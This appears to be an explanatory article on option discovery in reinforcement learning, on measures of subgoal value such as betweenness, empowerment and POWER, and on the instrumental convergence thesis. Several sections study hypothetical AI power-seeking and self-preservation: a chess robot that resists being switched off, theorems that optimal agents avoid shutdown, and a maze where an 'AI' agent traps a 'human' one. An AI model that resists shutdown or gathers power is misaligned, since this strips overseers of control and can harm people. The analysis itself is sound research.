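# What option and skill discovery methods in reinforcement learning learn as subgoals, and what this says about instrumental convergence

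## Options, subgoals and the instrumental convergence claim

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. In option discovery, also called skill discovery, the agent finds its own intermediate goals, such as reaching a doorway or picking up a key, instead of getting them from a programmer. Researchers developed these methods mainly to speed up learning, but the results are also relevant to the instrumental convergence thesis. This is a claim from the philosophy of AI that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as gaining power and resources. If the thesis holds for learning agents, the intermediate goals they discover are a natural place to look for evidence of it.

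### States, rewards and values

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, used a small world that many later researchers adopted. It is a grid of cells divided by walls into four rooms, with a one-cell hallway between each room and the next. Each cell is a state, a full description of the agent's situation. In every state the agent picks one of four actions: up, down, left or right. The agent moves in the chosen direction two times in three and otherwise slips in one of the other directions. If it would hit a wall, it stays where it is. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action. After every action the agent receives a number, the reward, which in the simplest task is 1 for finishing at a goal cell and 0 for everything else. The states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together form a Markov decision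 process, or MDP.

The agent tries to maximise the sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the next reward and r₂ the one after it. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state under a policy is the sum the agent can expect from there. Suppose moves always succeed, the step into the goal earns a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9, the figure Sutton and colleagues used. Under the best policy, a cell next to the goal has value 1, a cell two steps away 0.9, three steps away 0.81, and ten steps away about 0.39. Learning algorithms find these values by working backwards, because the best value of a state is the highest total, over the available actions, of the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the state that follows. The agent can then step to the neighbouring cell with the highest value. If γ is close to 1, the agent will take a long detour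 for a later gain.

### Options and their subgoals

An option packages a stretch of behaviour so that the agent can choose it as one move instead of deciding every step, which is slow when the goal is far away. Formally, an option is a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩. The initiation set I contains the states where the agent may start the option, π is the policy it follows while the option runs, and β gives the probability that the option stops in each state. Sutton and colleagues give the example of opening a door. The option is available wherever there is a door, its policy is to reach for, grasp and turn the knob, and it stops once the door is open. An ordinary action is an option that always lasts one step. Later papers often use the term "skills", usually for the different behaviours a single policy network produces when its extra input, a code z, is changed. A skill is also an option, typically one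 that can start anywhere and stops after a fixed number of steps.

In the four rooms, Sutton and colleagues built in eight options, two per room, each of which leads from anywhere in the room to one of its two hallways. They then compared how quickly a planning algorithm computed the values of states with and without these options. With single actions, correct values spread outward from the goal by one cell per sweep of the computation. With the hallway options, and a goal that was itself a hallway, every state had an accurate value after two sweeps. The options also helped in a harder test, where the goal was in the middle of a room. Hallway options alone could never solve that task, because they end only in hallways, but adding them to the single actions produced nearly correct values everywhere by the fourth sweep. Single actions alone would by then have covered only the cells within three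 steps of the goal.

Options never raise the best score an agent can reach, since some policy over single actions always does at least as well. They change how fast the agent learns or plans. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) warn in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of the field, that a poorly matched set of options can slow learning.

An option's subgoal is the condition it learns to bring about. The subgoal sets both the stopping rule and the training reward. If the subgoal is to reach a state b, the option stops at b, so β is 1 at b and 0 elsewhere. The option also receives a private reward of 1 at b and 0 elsewhere, separate from the environment's reward. Any standard learning algorithm can then find a policy π that maximises the private reward. Sutton and colleagues trained their hallway options this way, except that each option also ended, with a reward of 0, if the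 agent left the room by the wrong exit. The learned values settled close to the ideal ones even though the agent moved at random and the environment gave no reward. Sutton and colleagues took the subgoals as given and left open the question of where they come from.

Klissarov and colleagues sort the later answers by the source of the subgoal:

- Some methods draw the graph of states, with a link wherever one action leads from one state to another, and look for bottleneck states that many paths must pass through, or for directions that carry the agent across the graph.
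- Empowerment methods look for control, measured by how much the agent's next few actions can determine the state that follows.
- Methods based on distinguishable skills pay each skill for visiting states from which a second network can guess which skill is running.
- Option-critic methods use the task reward alone, and adjust the options' policies and stopping rules to earn more of it.
- Novelty methods pay an intrinsic reward, one that the agent computes for itself, for states it has rarely visited.
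- Language models can propose subgoals in words or write the option's reward function as code.

### The thesis and its two halves

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain drives, by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro (2009) illustrated this in *AGI-08 Talk* with a robot whose only goal is chess. The robot can't play if it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist being switched off. It also has a reason to acquire space, time, free energy and matter, because having more of these helps with almost any goal.

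Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its name and standard form. The thesis is that some instrumental values raise an agent's chances of success for nearly any final goal and in most circumstances, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued" by many agents. Bostrom's candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. He had reservations about calling these "drives", since people in modern societies have a convergent instrumental goal of filing tax returns but wouldn't normally be said to have a drive to do it.

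The instrumental convergence claim combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that power helps with most goals, and the second is that trained agents will pursue it. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, so money increases it and physical restraint reduces it. How useful power is in this sense depends largely on the agent's environment, so it can be studied mathematically without training an agent. The paper proves that in many MDPs, including many where the agent can be shut down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. These theorems concern optimal policies, and the paper leaves learned policies to future work.

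Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, separates the same two matters in a more general setting. He asks whether a rational agent with randomly generated final goals would be more likely than not to pursue a given thing. Despite the doubts of the philosophers Gallow and Thorstad, he finds at least some truth in the claim that such an agent would probably pursue power. He also finds that the claim may be of little use for prediction, because we often can't rank an agent's choices by power without already knowing something about its goals. Prediction is easier for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

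An agent may not pursue something that would be useful to it, and Bostrom gives some reasons why. An agent without an easy way to gather resources may find them not worth the effort, and one that arrives after strong rivals may find nothing left to take. He also says that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise an instrumental value. In reinforcement learning, an agent may also never discover an object's use during training, or may discount future rewards so steeply that a useful detour isn't worth taking.

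### A doorway, a pit and a key

Three properties of a discovered subgoal matter for the instrumental convergence thesis. The first is whether it lies on the way to many goals. Bottleneck methods are designed to find such subgoals, and Turner and colleagues describe bottleneck states as convergently instrumental. The second is whether reaching it keeps options open, which is the tendency their theorems describe. The third is whether reaching it gains the agent a resource in something like Omohundro's sense, meaning a lasting change to something other than the agent's own position or pose that makes later goals reachable or quicker to reach.

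A small example world shows how these can differ. A single doorway connects two rooms of 25 cells each. A pit in one wall has no way out. A key in the far corner of the left room opens a locked vault off the right room.

| Subgoal | On the way to many goals? | Keeps options open? | Gains a resource? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doorway | Yes | No better than the cells beside it | No |
| Pit | No | No, it ends them all | No |
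| Key | Only to goals in the vault | Yes, if the key might otherwise be lost | Yes |

If we ignore the pit and the vault, the agent must use the doorway for just over half of all possible trips between the other 50 cells, because 625 of the 1,225 pairs have one cell in each room. But an agent in the doorway can reach exactly the same cells as an agent anywhere else in the two rooms. It only gets to some of them sooner, and it loses that advantage as soon as it leaves the doorway.

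The pit has low power and is what Turner and colleagues call a terminal state, meaning that every action leaves the agent there. A discovery method can still select it. A skill that enters the pit and stays there is very easy to distinguish from the others, so a method that rewards distinguishable skills may reward it highly.

Whether the key is a bottleneck depends on what counts as a state. If a state records only the agent's location, the key's corner is a dead end. But a full description also records whether the agent is holding the key, and in the graph of those fuller states every route into the vault includes picking it up. That is why Klissarov and colleagues list keys alongside doorways as bottlenecks. Unlike a doorway, the key travels with the agent and shortens each later trip to the vault. Whether picking it up early also keeps options open depends on whether the key can disappear.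 If it will always stay in its corner, an agent without it can still fetch it and enter the vault, so picking it up early only saves time. If it can disappear, picking it up early protects the agent's access to all the goals in the vault.

### Told and untold subgoals

Researchers give most discovery methods a definition of what to look for, which makes the output easy to misread. One common measure, betweenness, counts how often a state lies on the shortest paths between other states. In its plain form, it will pick out the doorway in the two-room world whatever the agent's task is, even if the agent has none. Klissarov and colleagues point out that bottlenecks reflect how the world's transitions work, not what the reward is. This lets engineers use the same options for many tasks, but it also makes the bottlenecks almost worthless as evidence about what agents pursue. Sutton and colleagues'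 randomly moving agent learned eight reliable ways of getting to hallways in a world that gave no reward, because the researchers had put the private reward there.

A told subgoal is one that the designer's objective names or rewards, directly or through a formula. An untold subgoal appears in an agent that is rewarded for something else. Told subgoals can still support the usefulness claim. For example, the hallway options sped up planning towards a goal in the middle of a room. The pursuit claim, however, needs evidence from untold subgoals. Omohundro's definition also requires this, since a tendency that is present unless someone counteracts it should appear without anyone putting it in.

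A 2002 method by Stolle and Precup, as described by Klissarov and colleagues, falls in between. It looks for states an agent visits repeatedly while solving many different tasks. A formula still selects the states, but it uses the behaviour of an agent that has goals to reach. Option-critic is closer to the case where the agent isn't told which states to seek. Its options were trained only on the task reward, and in some of the original experiments they learned to stop at bottleneck states. This is better evidence, but it has a limit. When a doorway is the only route, every successful agent passes through it, so passing through doesn't show a preference, and the agent could learn only whether to end an option there.

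Stronger evidence would come from a case in which the agent could have done without the subgoal. In the two-room world, an experiment could reward the agent only for reaching a goal cell, change the goal from episode to episode, and reveal it only after the agent has passed the turning for the key. If the agent regularly takes extra steps to collect the key before the goal is revealed, it is acquiring a resource with no reward attached. A control run with a key that opens nothing would show whether the agent responds to the key's use or merely to an unusual object. The mix of training tasks also matters. If nine in ten episodes end in the vault, the task reward reinforces collecting keys almost as directly as a bonus for picking them up would, so the result is weak evidence about goals in general.

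An agent that ignores the key is only limited evidence against the thesis. It may never have carried the key to the vault during training, in which case it had no chance to learn that the key was useful. Its behavior would then count against the pursuit claim for that agent and training run, but not against the usefulness claim.

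## Theory: lying on the way to many goals is not the same as having power

A doorway and a key can each help an agent with many goals, but in different ways, and researchers use different formulas to measure them. The main measures are betweenness, from graph theory; empowerment, from information theory; and Turner and colleagues' POWER. POWER measures how well an agent could do from a state on average over many possible goals. These measures can give conflicting results even in a world of five states.

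### The three formulas

Şimşek and Barto (2008), in *Skill characterization based on betweenness*, proposed that the states most useful for getting around the graph of states make good subgoals. For each state v they compute

b(v) = Σ w_st · σ_st(v) / σ_st

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of a start s and a destination t, with s, t and v all different. σ_st is the number of shortest paths from s to t, and σ_st(v) is the number of those paths that pass through v. If a pair has two shortest paths and only one passes through v, the pair adds one half. The weight w_st lets some trips count for more than others, for instance because they earn more reward. If every weight is 1, the formula gives standard betweenness. Şimşek and Barto choose as subgoals the states that score higher than their immediate neighbours.

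Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce their measure with the question of whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes even with no bottle to open, because it is good to be prepared. The n-step empowerment of a state s is

𝔈ₙ(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; S | s)

Here A₁ to Aₙ are the agent's next n actions and S is what its sensors register afterwards. I is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the actions reduces an observer's uncertainty about the result. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing action sequences at random, so empowerment depends on what the agent could do, not on what it does. When the outcome of every action is certain, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in n steps. Empowerment is then 3 bits if the agent can reach eight states and 0 if it can reach only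 one.

Turner and colleagues define POWER as

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

A reward function R assigns each state a reward, which the agent receives whenever it is in that state. V*(s, γ) is the value of s under the best policy for R, and E averages over reward functions drawn from some distribution. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts. The factor in front turns a discounted total into something like an average reward per step. For example, an agent that receives a reward of 1 at every later step has V*(s, γ) − R(s) = γ/(1 − γ), so its score is 1.

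In the examples below, each state's reward is independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. An agent that can immediately move to any of k states and stay there gets the highest of their rewards, which is k/(k + 1) on average. This is 1/2 for one state, 2/3 for two and 3/4 for three.

### Two rooms and a door

Suppose one room has cells a1 and a2, another has cells b1 and b2, and a door cell d lies between them. The agent can step between the two cells of a room, and between d and any of the other four. It can also stay where it is, and every move succeeds.

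Every trip from one room to the other passes through d. There are eight such trips, counting both directions, so d has a betweenness of 8. The other cells have a betweenness of 0, because no shortest path between two other cells passes through them.

The door also has the highest one-step empowerment. From d the agent can be in any of five cells after one step, which gives log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. From a room cell it can be in only three, which gives 1.58 bits. After two steps, however, it can be in any of the five cells wherever it starts, so all cells have the same two-step empowerment.

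POWER at d is 5/6 whatever the discount rate, because the agent can go straight to the best of the five cells. An agent in a1 does worse only if the best cell is in the other room, which is true for two in five reward functions, because it must first spend a step at d. In these cases the best cell's reward averages 5/6 and the door's averages 5/12, so the agent loses an average of 5/12 for one step, which the formula weights by 1 − γ. A room cell's POWER is therefore lower than the door's by at most 2/5 × 5/12 × (1 − γ), or (1 − γ)/6. The true gap can be smaller, since an agent with a low γ may do better by staying at a good cell nearby.

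At γ = 0.9 the gap is at most 0.017, and at γ = 0.99 it is at most 0.0017. For an agent that cares only about its next step, the room cell scores 3/4 and the door scores 5/6. So the door gives a short-sighted agent somewhat more power than the room cell does, but gives a far-sighted agent almost no extra power, although the door's betweenness is 8 in both cases.

### A pit beside a1

Now add a pit that the agent can enter only from a1 and can never leave.

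| | Door d | a1 | a2, b1 or b2 | Pit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betweenness without the pit | 8 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Betweenness with the pit | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| One-step empowerment with the pit | 2.32 bits | 2 bits | 1.58 bits | 0 bits |
| POWER with the pit, γ near 1 | 6/7 | 6/7 | 6/7 | 1/2 |

The betweenness of a1 rises from 0 to 4 because trips to the pit from a2, d, b1 and b2 all pass through it. The trips from b1 and b2 also pass through the door, d, raising its betweenness from 8 to 10. A method that looks for high betweenness would therefore score a1 higher than before, only because a1 leads to a place with no way out. One-step empowerment has a similar flaw. It rises from 1.58 to 2 bits at a1 because falling into the pit counts as one more outcome the agent can bring about.

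POWER is lower in the pit than elsewhere, because a far-sighted agent outside the pit can choose among six places to end up, while an agent inside has only one. But the pit also raises POWER everywhere else, from 5/6 to 6/7, because it is the best place to be under one in six of the reward functions. If it were not the best place under any reward function, POWER elsewhere would stay at 5/6. Şimşek and Barto's weights allow a similar correction. If trips into the pit have a weight of 0, a1's score returns to 0 and the door's to 8. Both corrections require knowing something about which destinations matter.

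### A key that opens room b

Suppose we remove the pit, lock room b and put a key at a2. The agent picks up the key by stepping onto a2 and can't put it down. It needs the key to enter b1 or b2.

Suppose first that goals concern only the agent's position. A far-sighted agent with the key can settle in any of five cells, so its POWER is 5/6. An agent without the key can still fetch it, so its POWER also approaches 5/6 as γ approaches 1. If something destroys the key before the agent gets it, the agent can settle in only three cells and its POWER falls to 3/4.

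Losing the key therefore affects POWER very differently from not yet having it. At d, an agent without the key needs two extra steps to reach room b, which lowers its POWER by at most (1 − γ²)/6, or 0.032 at γ = 0.9. This loss approaches zero as γ approaches 1. If the key no longer exists, POWER at d is lower by 1/12, or 0.083, for every γ.

Even so, most of these goals give the agent no reason to fetch the key. Starting at d with γ near 1, the agent needs the key for the two in five reward functions that favour b1 or b2, picks it up without needing it for the one in five that favours a2, and never picks it up for the other two in five. POWER averages over goals, but each agent in the average knows its goal from the start. Picking up a key in case it proves useful makes sense only for an agent that doesn't yet know what its goal will be.

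The result changes if goals can also depend on whether the agent has the key. Before picking it up, the agent can settle in d or a1 without the key, or in any of the five cells with it, so it has seven possible end states and a POWER of 7/8. After picking it up, only the five end states with the key remain, and POWER falls to 5/6. Three-step empowerment at d also falls, from 2.81 to 2.32 bits, if the agent can sense whether it has the key. Yet fetching the key is optimal for five in seven reward functions, because five of the seven end states include holding it. The state in which the agent has just picked up the key also has a betweenness of 8, the same as the door in the original world.

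In this version, the key lies on the way to most goals and taking it is usually optimal, but taking it reduces POWER because the agent can't get rid of it. If the agent could put the key down again, taking it would not reduce a far-sighted agent's POWER.

### A model in which resources never get in the way

Arguments about resources usually assume that having more of them can't hurt. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built that assumption into a mathematical model. They divide a universe into regions, each in some state. At each time step, the agent chooses an action for each region, and the resources it assigns there determine which actions are available. Actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's total score is the sum of its scores for the regions' final states, and it follows the best strategy available.

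The model's theorems concern a region that the agent doesn't care about. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a series of actions there a "cheap lunch" if it gains resources without permanently losing any, like building solar panels that generate at least as much energy as it took to build them. A "free lunch" needs no resources to start. If a cheap lunch uses only resources that an optimal strategy doesn't use, then at least one optimal strategy takes new resources from the region. This is a weak result, because another optimal strategy may leave the region alone.

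A stronger theorem adds the condition that the new resources let the agent achieve a better result elsewhere than it could without them. Every optimal strategy then takes resources from the region. This also holds for an agent that does care about the region, if the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a universe made of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or use one unit to flip a bit between 0 and 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose it starts with no energy. One region it cares about contains three 0s, and another that it doesn't care about contains three unburnt bits. The best strategy is to burn all three bits in the second region and use the energy to turn the three 0s into 1s. Even if the agent also cares about the second region, it will change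 that region by setting bits to 1 or burning them, leaving at most one 0 there.

The model supports the claim that resources are useful, but largely because of its assumptions. The score depends on the regions and not on what the agent holds, so holding something can't in itself lower the score. This matches the version of the key example in which goals concern only position. Only the final state counts, so time spent gathering resources doesn't lower the score either. The stronger theorem applies only when the resources allow a better result, which is true for two in five goals in the key example.

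Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their theorems aren't mathematically difficult and will seem trivial to readers who already find Omohundro's argument obvious. They add that their model isn't suited to working out when an agent with limited abilities would start to behave this way. The model also treats the agent as separate from its environment, which makes self-preservation awkward to represent.

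### More options usually mean more POWER

Turner and colleagues ask which features of an environment give some states more POWER than others, without singling out any resource in advance. Their theorems apply well beyond uniformly random rewards.

They describe the agent's choices at a state by the futures available from it. Each policy produces one future, a discounted record of how much time the agent spends in each state. Futures that are never the single best choice under any reward function can be ignored. If swapping some states turns the remaining futures from one state into futures available from a second, then the second state has at least as much POWER as the first for most reward functions.

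Here, "most" means that for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards among the states favour the second state as favour the first. For example, in the world with the pit, a reward of 1 in one state and 0 in the other five can be arranged in six ways. As γ approaches 1, the door has more POWER than the pit in five of these cases and the same in the sixth, where the 1 is in the pit.

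A state's POWER also depends on whether the agent can remain in the states it reaches from there. Turner and colleagues consider a state where the agent can either stay or visit a neighbour from which it must come straight back. With uniform rewards and γ near 1, this state's POWER is 7/12. It would be 1/2 if the agent could only stay, and 2/3 if the agent could remain in either state.

A related theorem compares two actions, where the futures that follow the first include a copy of those that follow the second. Under certain conditions, the first action leads to at least as much POWER for most reward functions, and is at least as likely to be optimal. The POWER result requires, among other conditions, that the agent can't return after taking the second action. The theorem therefore fits irreversible choices, such as breaking a vase, much better than reversible ones, such as walking from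 one room to another.

Turner and colleagues' result on shutdown concerns agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time (γ = 1). For any state where the agent could stay forever, ending up somewhere else is at least as likely to be optimal for most reward functions. The agent could still pass through an ordinary state, as a robot might cross the middle of a room without settling there. But it can never leave a shutdown state, so it can avoid ending up there only by never entering.

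This result applies to Pac-Man when other rewards replace the usual score. If a ghost catches the player, the game enters a single final state, while a surviving player can still reach thousands of others. For most reward functions, an agent that maximises average reward therefore avoids immediate capture. In the small world with a pit, the corresponding share of uniformly random reward functions is five in six.

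The theorems cover only finite worlds that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems count rearranged reward functions equally, whereas designers choose rewards for a purpose. They also conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources when γ is close to 1.

### Worlds where every move can be undone

Turner and colleagues' Proposition 5.5 limits how much POWER can differ between two states when the agent can move from either one to the other in a single step with certainty. If all rewards lie between b and c, the difference is at most (c − b)(1 − γ), because an agent in the worse state can move to the better one and lose only a single step. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the POWER of neighbouring cells can differ by at most 0.01, and that of cells ten reversible steps apart by at most 0.1.

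This is a problem for one reading of the early work on bottlenecks. *Q-Cut* (Menache, Mannor and Shimkin, 2002) describes an algorithm that finds narrow passages between a starting state and a goal. Turner and colleagues call these "convergently instrumental bottleneck states". The phrase fits a doorway, because the agent must go through it to reach any goal in the next room.

But a doorway need not have much more POWER than the cells around it. In Menache and colleagues' experiments, the agent can cross the mazes' rooms and passages in both directions, and after reaching the goal it starts again in the first room. Proposition 5.5 doesn't apply directly, because one move in ten doesn't go as the agent chose. A failed move only delays the agent, though, and it can try again, so POWER still becomes the same everywhere in these mazes, doorways included, as γ approaches 1.

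Menache and colleagues used γ = 0.9. Even if no move failed, the bound would then allow neighbouring cells to differ in power by up to a tenth of the range of rewards. So being near a doorway may be worth something to an agent that discounts this heavily, but only because it saves time. Although the algorithm is good evidence that some states are useful for many trips, it is poor evidence that agents gain lasting power by reaching them.

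### When seeking POWER is a detour

An optimal agent does not always move towards states with more POWER. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in an appendix. The agent can go north, to a state from which it can reach three final outcomes, or north-east, to a state from which it can reach only two of them. With uniform rewards and γ = 1, the northern state has a POWER of 3/4 and the north-eastern one 2/3. Yet going north is optimal for only 1/3 of reward functions, and going north-east for 2/3. The agent should go north only if its favourite outcome is the one it can't reach by going north-east, because going north is a detour to the other two.

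The two differ because POWER is an average over goals, and an action can raise the average without being optimal for most of them. The reverse happens in the locked room, where taking the permanent key lowers POWER but is optimal for five in seven reward functions. So knowing which of two states has more POWER is not enough to predict where an optimal agent will go. The theorems about forks avoid this problem by placing conditions on the structure of the environment.

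An agent that is still learning may also be unable to use the options available to it. In another appendix, Turner and colleagues compare two states in which an agent has an enormous number of possible actions. In the first state, half the actions lead to one outcome and half to another. In the second, one action leads to one outcome, another action leads to a second, and all the rest lead to a third. An optimal agent has more POWER in the second state because it can choose among three outcomes instead of two. An agent that learns by trying random actions will almost certainly find only one of those three, so the first state is better for it in practice.

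To handle such cases, Turner and colleagues define a second version of POWER that replaces the best policy for each goal with the best one the agent knows. This version increases as the agent learns more about its world. It is also better suited to studying trained agents, but calculating it requires knowing what policy the agent would produce for every goal.

### Disputes over what to count

Turner and colleagues argue that POWER is a better measure of control than empowerment. One of their objections is that someone has to choose empowerment's horizon n, which has no connection with how the agent discounts the future. In some environments, empowerment also never converges as n grows. For example, an agent that must repeatedly step to one of two neighbouring states and then return has 1 bit of empowerment when n is odd and 0 bits when n is even. Its POWER converges to 7/12 as the discount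 factor γ approaches 1.

Turner and colleagues also object that empowerment counts the states an agent can reach after n steps and ignores what it can choose along the way. Suppose an agent passes through one of two states and then ends in one of two others. In one world its first choice determines where it ends, and in another it can choose again. Empowerment is 1 bit at every horizon in both worlds, but an agent that cares about both stages is better off with two free choices. They accept that a version of empowerment based on whole trajectories could solve this.

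Salge and colleagues describe a further difficulty with long horizons. In a maze of 100 cells, an agent with 100 steps can reach every cell from every other, so empowerment is the same everywhere and gives the agent no reason to prefer any cell. Empowerment is also the same everywhere if the agent's sensors record every action it has taken, because each sequence of actions then leads to a different sensor reading, wherever the agent starts.

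POWER can become the same in every state for a similar reason, which has led to a dispute about how much the theorems depend on how states are defined. Suppose each state includes a full log of the actions the agent has attempted, and the same number of actions is always available. The agent can then never return to an earlier state, and every state leads to an identical branching tree of future states. If each state has its own independent random reward, all states have the same POWER. Even the pit has as much POWER as the door, because the log keeps growing there.

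Critics conclude that a harmless change of description can remove the tendency to seek power. Defenders reply that the change isn't harmless, because it adds a huge number of goals about the log itself. These goals can directly reward any sequence of actions, so unsurprisingly they favour no particular behaviour. If rewards depend only on the physical world, the original differences return. A security camera that records the agent wouldn't have the same effect as the log, because a destroyed agent can no longer influence what the camera records.

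A similar disagreement concerns Pac-Man. If the game-over screen counted as a vast number of separate states, most reward functions would make it optimal to die immediately. Defenders of the theorems answer that analysts can't choose how to count states, because the agent's inputs determine which states it can tell apart. The number of game-over states therefore depends on how engineers built the agent.

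That answer settles the list of states for a particular system, but not which goals the system is likely to have. The example with the key shows why this matters. The agent, the rooms and the key are the same in both versions, but taking the key is a disadvantage if some possible goal involves not having it, and neutral otherwise.

### POWER computed in a maze

The examples so far are small enough to solve by hand. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, computed POWER for a 31-cell maze, first with one agent and then with two. They drew many reward functions at random, found an optimal policy for each and averaged the results. The figures therefore show what would be best in a known world, not what an agent learned from limited experience.

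With one agent and γ = 0.01, POWER was highest at junctions, as the formula predicts. When γ is close to 0, POWER is k/(k + 1), where k is the number of cells the agent can occupy after one step, including its current one. A dead end has two such cells and scores about 2/3, a corridor cell has three and scores about 3/4, and a junction of three corridors has four and scores about 4/5.

For far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99), the highest scores moved to cells near the centre of the maze, from which no goal is very far away. Being near the centre mattered more than having many exits. But every move in the one-agent maze can be undone, so Proposition 5.5 limits the difference in score between neighbouring cells to 0.01, and the centre is only slightly better than other places for a far-sighted agent to wait.

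The two-agent experiments test whether one agent's pursuit of POWER tends to come at another's expense, a question Turner and colleagues left open. Harris and simonsdsuo call the agents H, for a human, and A, for a powerful AI. They first computed H's best policies in a fixed environment, then froze those policies and computed A's best responses to them. The two agents' goals were statistically independent, so neither had any built-in reason to help or harm the other.

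In the first version, the agents could occupy the same cell and pass through each other. With γ = 0.1, H's POWER tended to be lower when A's was higher, with a correlation of −0.54 across the 961 combinations of positions. In one comparison, H's POWER was 0.680 when A stood in a corridor and 0.653 when A stood at a junction, where A had more options.

Two features of the design contribute to this apparent conflict between agents with unrelated goals. Each agent's rewards depend on where both agents are, so A can affect H's reward by moving, even though it can't block H's path. A also adapts fully to H, which never adapts in return. Harris and simonsdsuo chose this order to represent an AI that learns much faster than people do. Because H can't respond, the results may not carry over to agents that learn together.

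They then added a rule that the agents couldn't share a cell. For short-sighted agents, this weakened the conflict, and the correlation went from −0.54 to −0.45. Both agents lose options when they stand next to each other, so both do better with some distance. H's POWER was now higher with A at the junction (0.651) than with A beside it in the corridor (0.640), the reverse of the earlier result.

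For far-sighted agents, with γ = 0.99, the same rule made the conflict worse, and the correlation went from −0.32 to −0.45. A could now trap H in a dead-end corridor in the maze's upper right corner by standing at the exit. A's POWER was highest in exactly the states where it was close enough to do this, and H's POWER was low in those states. Harris and simonsdsuo noticed that the advantage appeared fairly abruptly as they raised γ above 0.9. Below that level, being able to block the corridor did not visibly increase A's POWER.

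## Experiments in small known worlds: doorways, pick-up points and far corners

Researchers tested the first option discovery methods in worlds small enough to list every state, so anyone can easily check whether the agent found the doorway. Bottleneck methods usually found it, but in worlds with objects they mostly found other subgoals, such as the moment a taxi picks up its passenger. Later methods, which use the eigenvectors of the state graph, often send the agent to a far corner instead.

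### Finding doorways from experience

McGovern and Barto's diverse density method, published in 2001, compares an agent's successful attempts at a task with its failures. It chooses as subgoals the states that the agent visits often in successful attempts and seldom in failed ones. If the goal is in the next room, the doorway is such a state. But the method can't start until the agent has completed the task at least once, and it usually needs many more successes. Şimşek and Barto add that it misses any bottleneck that isn't on the way to the current goal.

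The Q-Cut algorithm of Menache and colleagues needs no successes. It records the agent's moves as a graph and treats the links as pipes. A link's capacity is the share of visits to a state after which the agent made that particular move. The algorithm picks a source and a target state, then finds the set of links with the smallest total capacity whose removal would separate them. It accepts this cut only if a few links separate two large groups of states, which it measures by

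quality = (states on the source side × states on the target side) / links cut

In a world of two 25-cell rooms joined by a one-cell doorway, cutting the link between the left room and the doorway gives 25 × 26 / 1 = 650, while cutting off a corner cell gives only 1 × 50 / 2 = 25. The state just across an accepted cut, here the doorway, becomes the subgoal. The agent then learns an option for reaching it by replaying its recorded moves with an artificial reward at the doorway.

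In Menache and colleagues' two-room mazes, agents using Q-Cut improved noticeably within two or three episodes and came close to the best route within 20 to 30. Agents using diverse density had needed about 25 episodes to improve significantly in the maze with one passage. In a six-room maze, an extended version of Q-Cut divided the graph at each bottleneck and then searched the parts separately. On average, it found its first bottleneck midway through the first episode and two more by the middle of the second.

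Şimşek and Barto (2004), in *Using Relative Novelty to Identify Useful Temporal Abstractions in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for subgoals without using a graph. Their subgoals were "access states", such as doorways, elevators and airports, which let the agent into parts of the world that are otherwise hard to reach. They define the novelty of a state as 1/√n, where n is the number of recent visits, and score each state by dividing the novelty of the states that come after it by the novelty of those that came before. For example, if an agent has visited each nearby cell in a room nine times, those cells have a novelty of 1/3. If it then walks through a doorway into cells it is visiting for the first time, which have a novelty of 1, the doorway scores 3.

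A state can score high once just because the agent stumbled into a corner it hadn't visited, so the algorithm looks at how often a state scores above 2. In a two-room world, the doorway did so about 7% of the time and other cells about 0.6% of the time. The algorithm picked out the doorway in 25 of 30 runs, and 96% of all its subgoals were within two steps of it. This test favors the algorithm, because Şimşek and Barto had tuned it in the same world. With the same settings in the six-room maze, it produced an average of 15.3 subgoals per run. Of these, 30% were doorways and 24% were next to one. Almost half were neither, but the agent still learned much faster than one without options.

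Şimşek, Wolfe and Barto (2005) returned to cutting graphs in *Identifying Useful Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning by Local Graph Partitioning*, but their L-Cut algorithm builds each graph from only the agent's most recent moves, up to 500 at a time. Cutting the whole graph fails in their example of an open grid with one long-range shortcut, because a cut through the middle borders 20 ordinary cells as well as the two ends of the shortcut. A graph of recent moves is more likely to show two clumps of cells connected only by the shortcut. L-Cut looks for divisions that the agent rarely crosses, and accepts a state as a subgoal if it borders such a division in more than a quarter of the graphs that contain it.

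In the two-room world, L-Cut found exactly one subgoal in each of 50 trials. It was the doorway in 34 of them and a cell next to the doorway in the other 16. Şimşek and colleagues also tested an agent with about as many options but randomly chosen subgoals. Those options didn't help, so the benefit of L-Cut didn't come merely from having options.

In their two-room world, Şimşek and Barto found that betweenness, which counts the shortest paths through a state, was highest at the two cells on either side of the doorway, rather than at the doorway itself. With rooms of 25 cells, the doorway is on all 1,250 trips between rooms, counting both directions. The cell just inside the left room is on the 1,248 trips between the other 24 cells of its room and the 26 cells beyond it. It is also on some trips within its own room, so its total is slightly higher.

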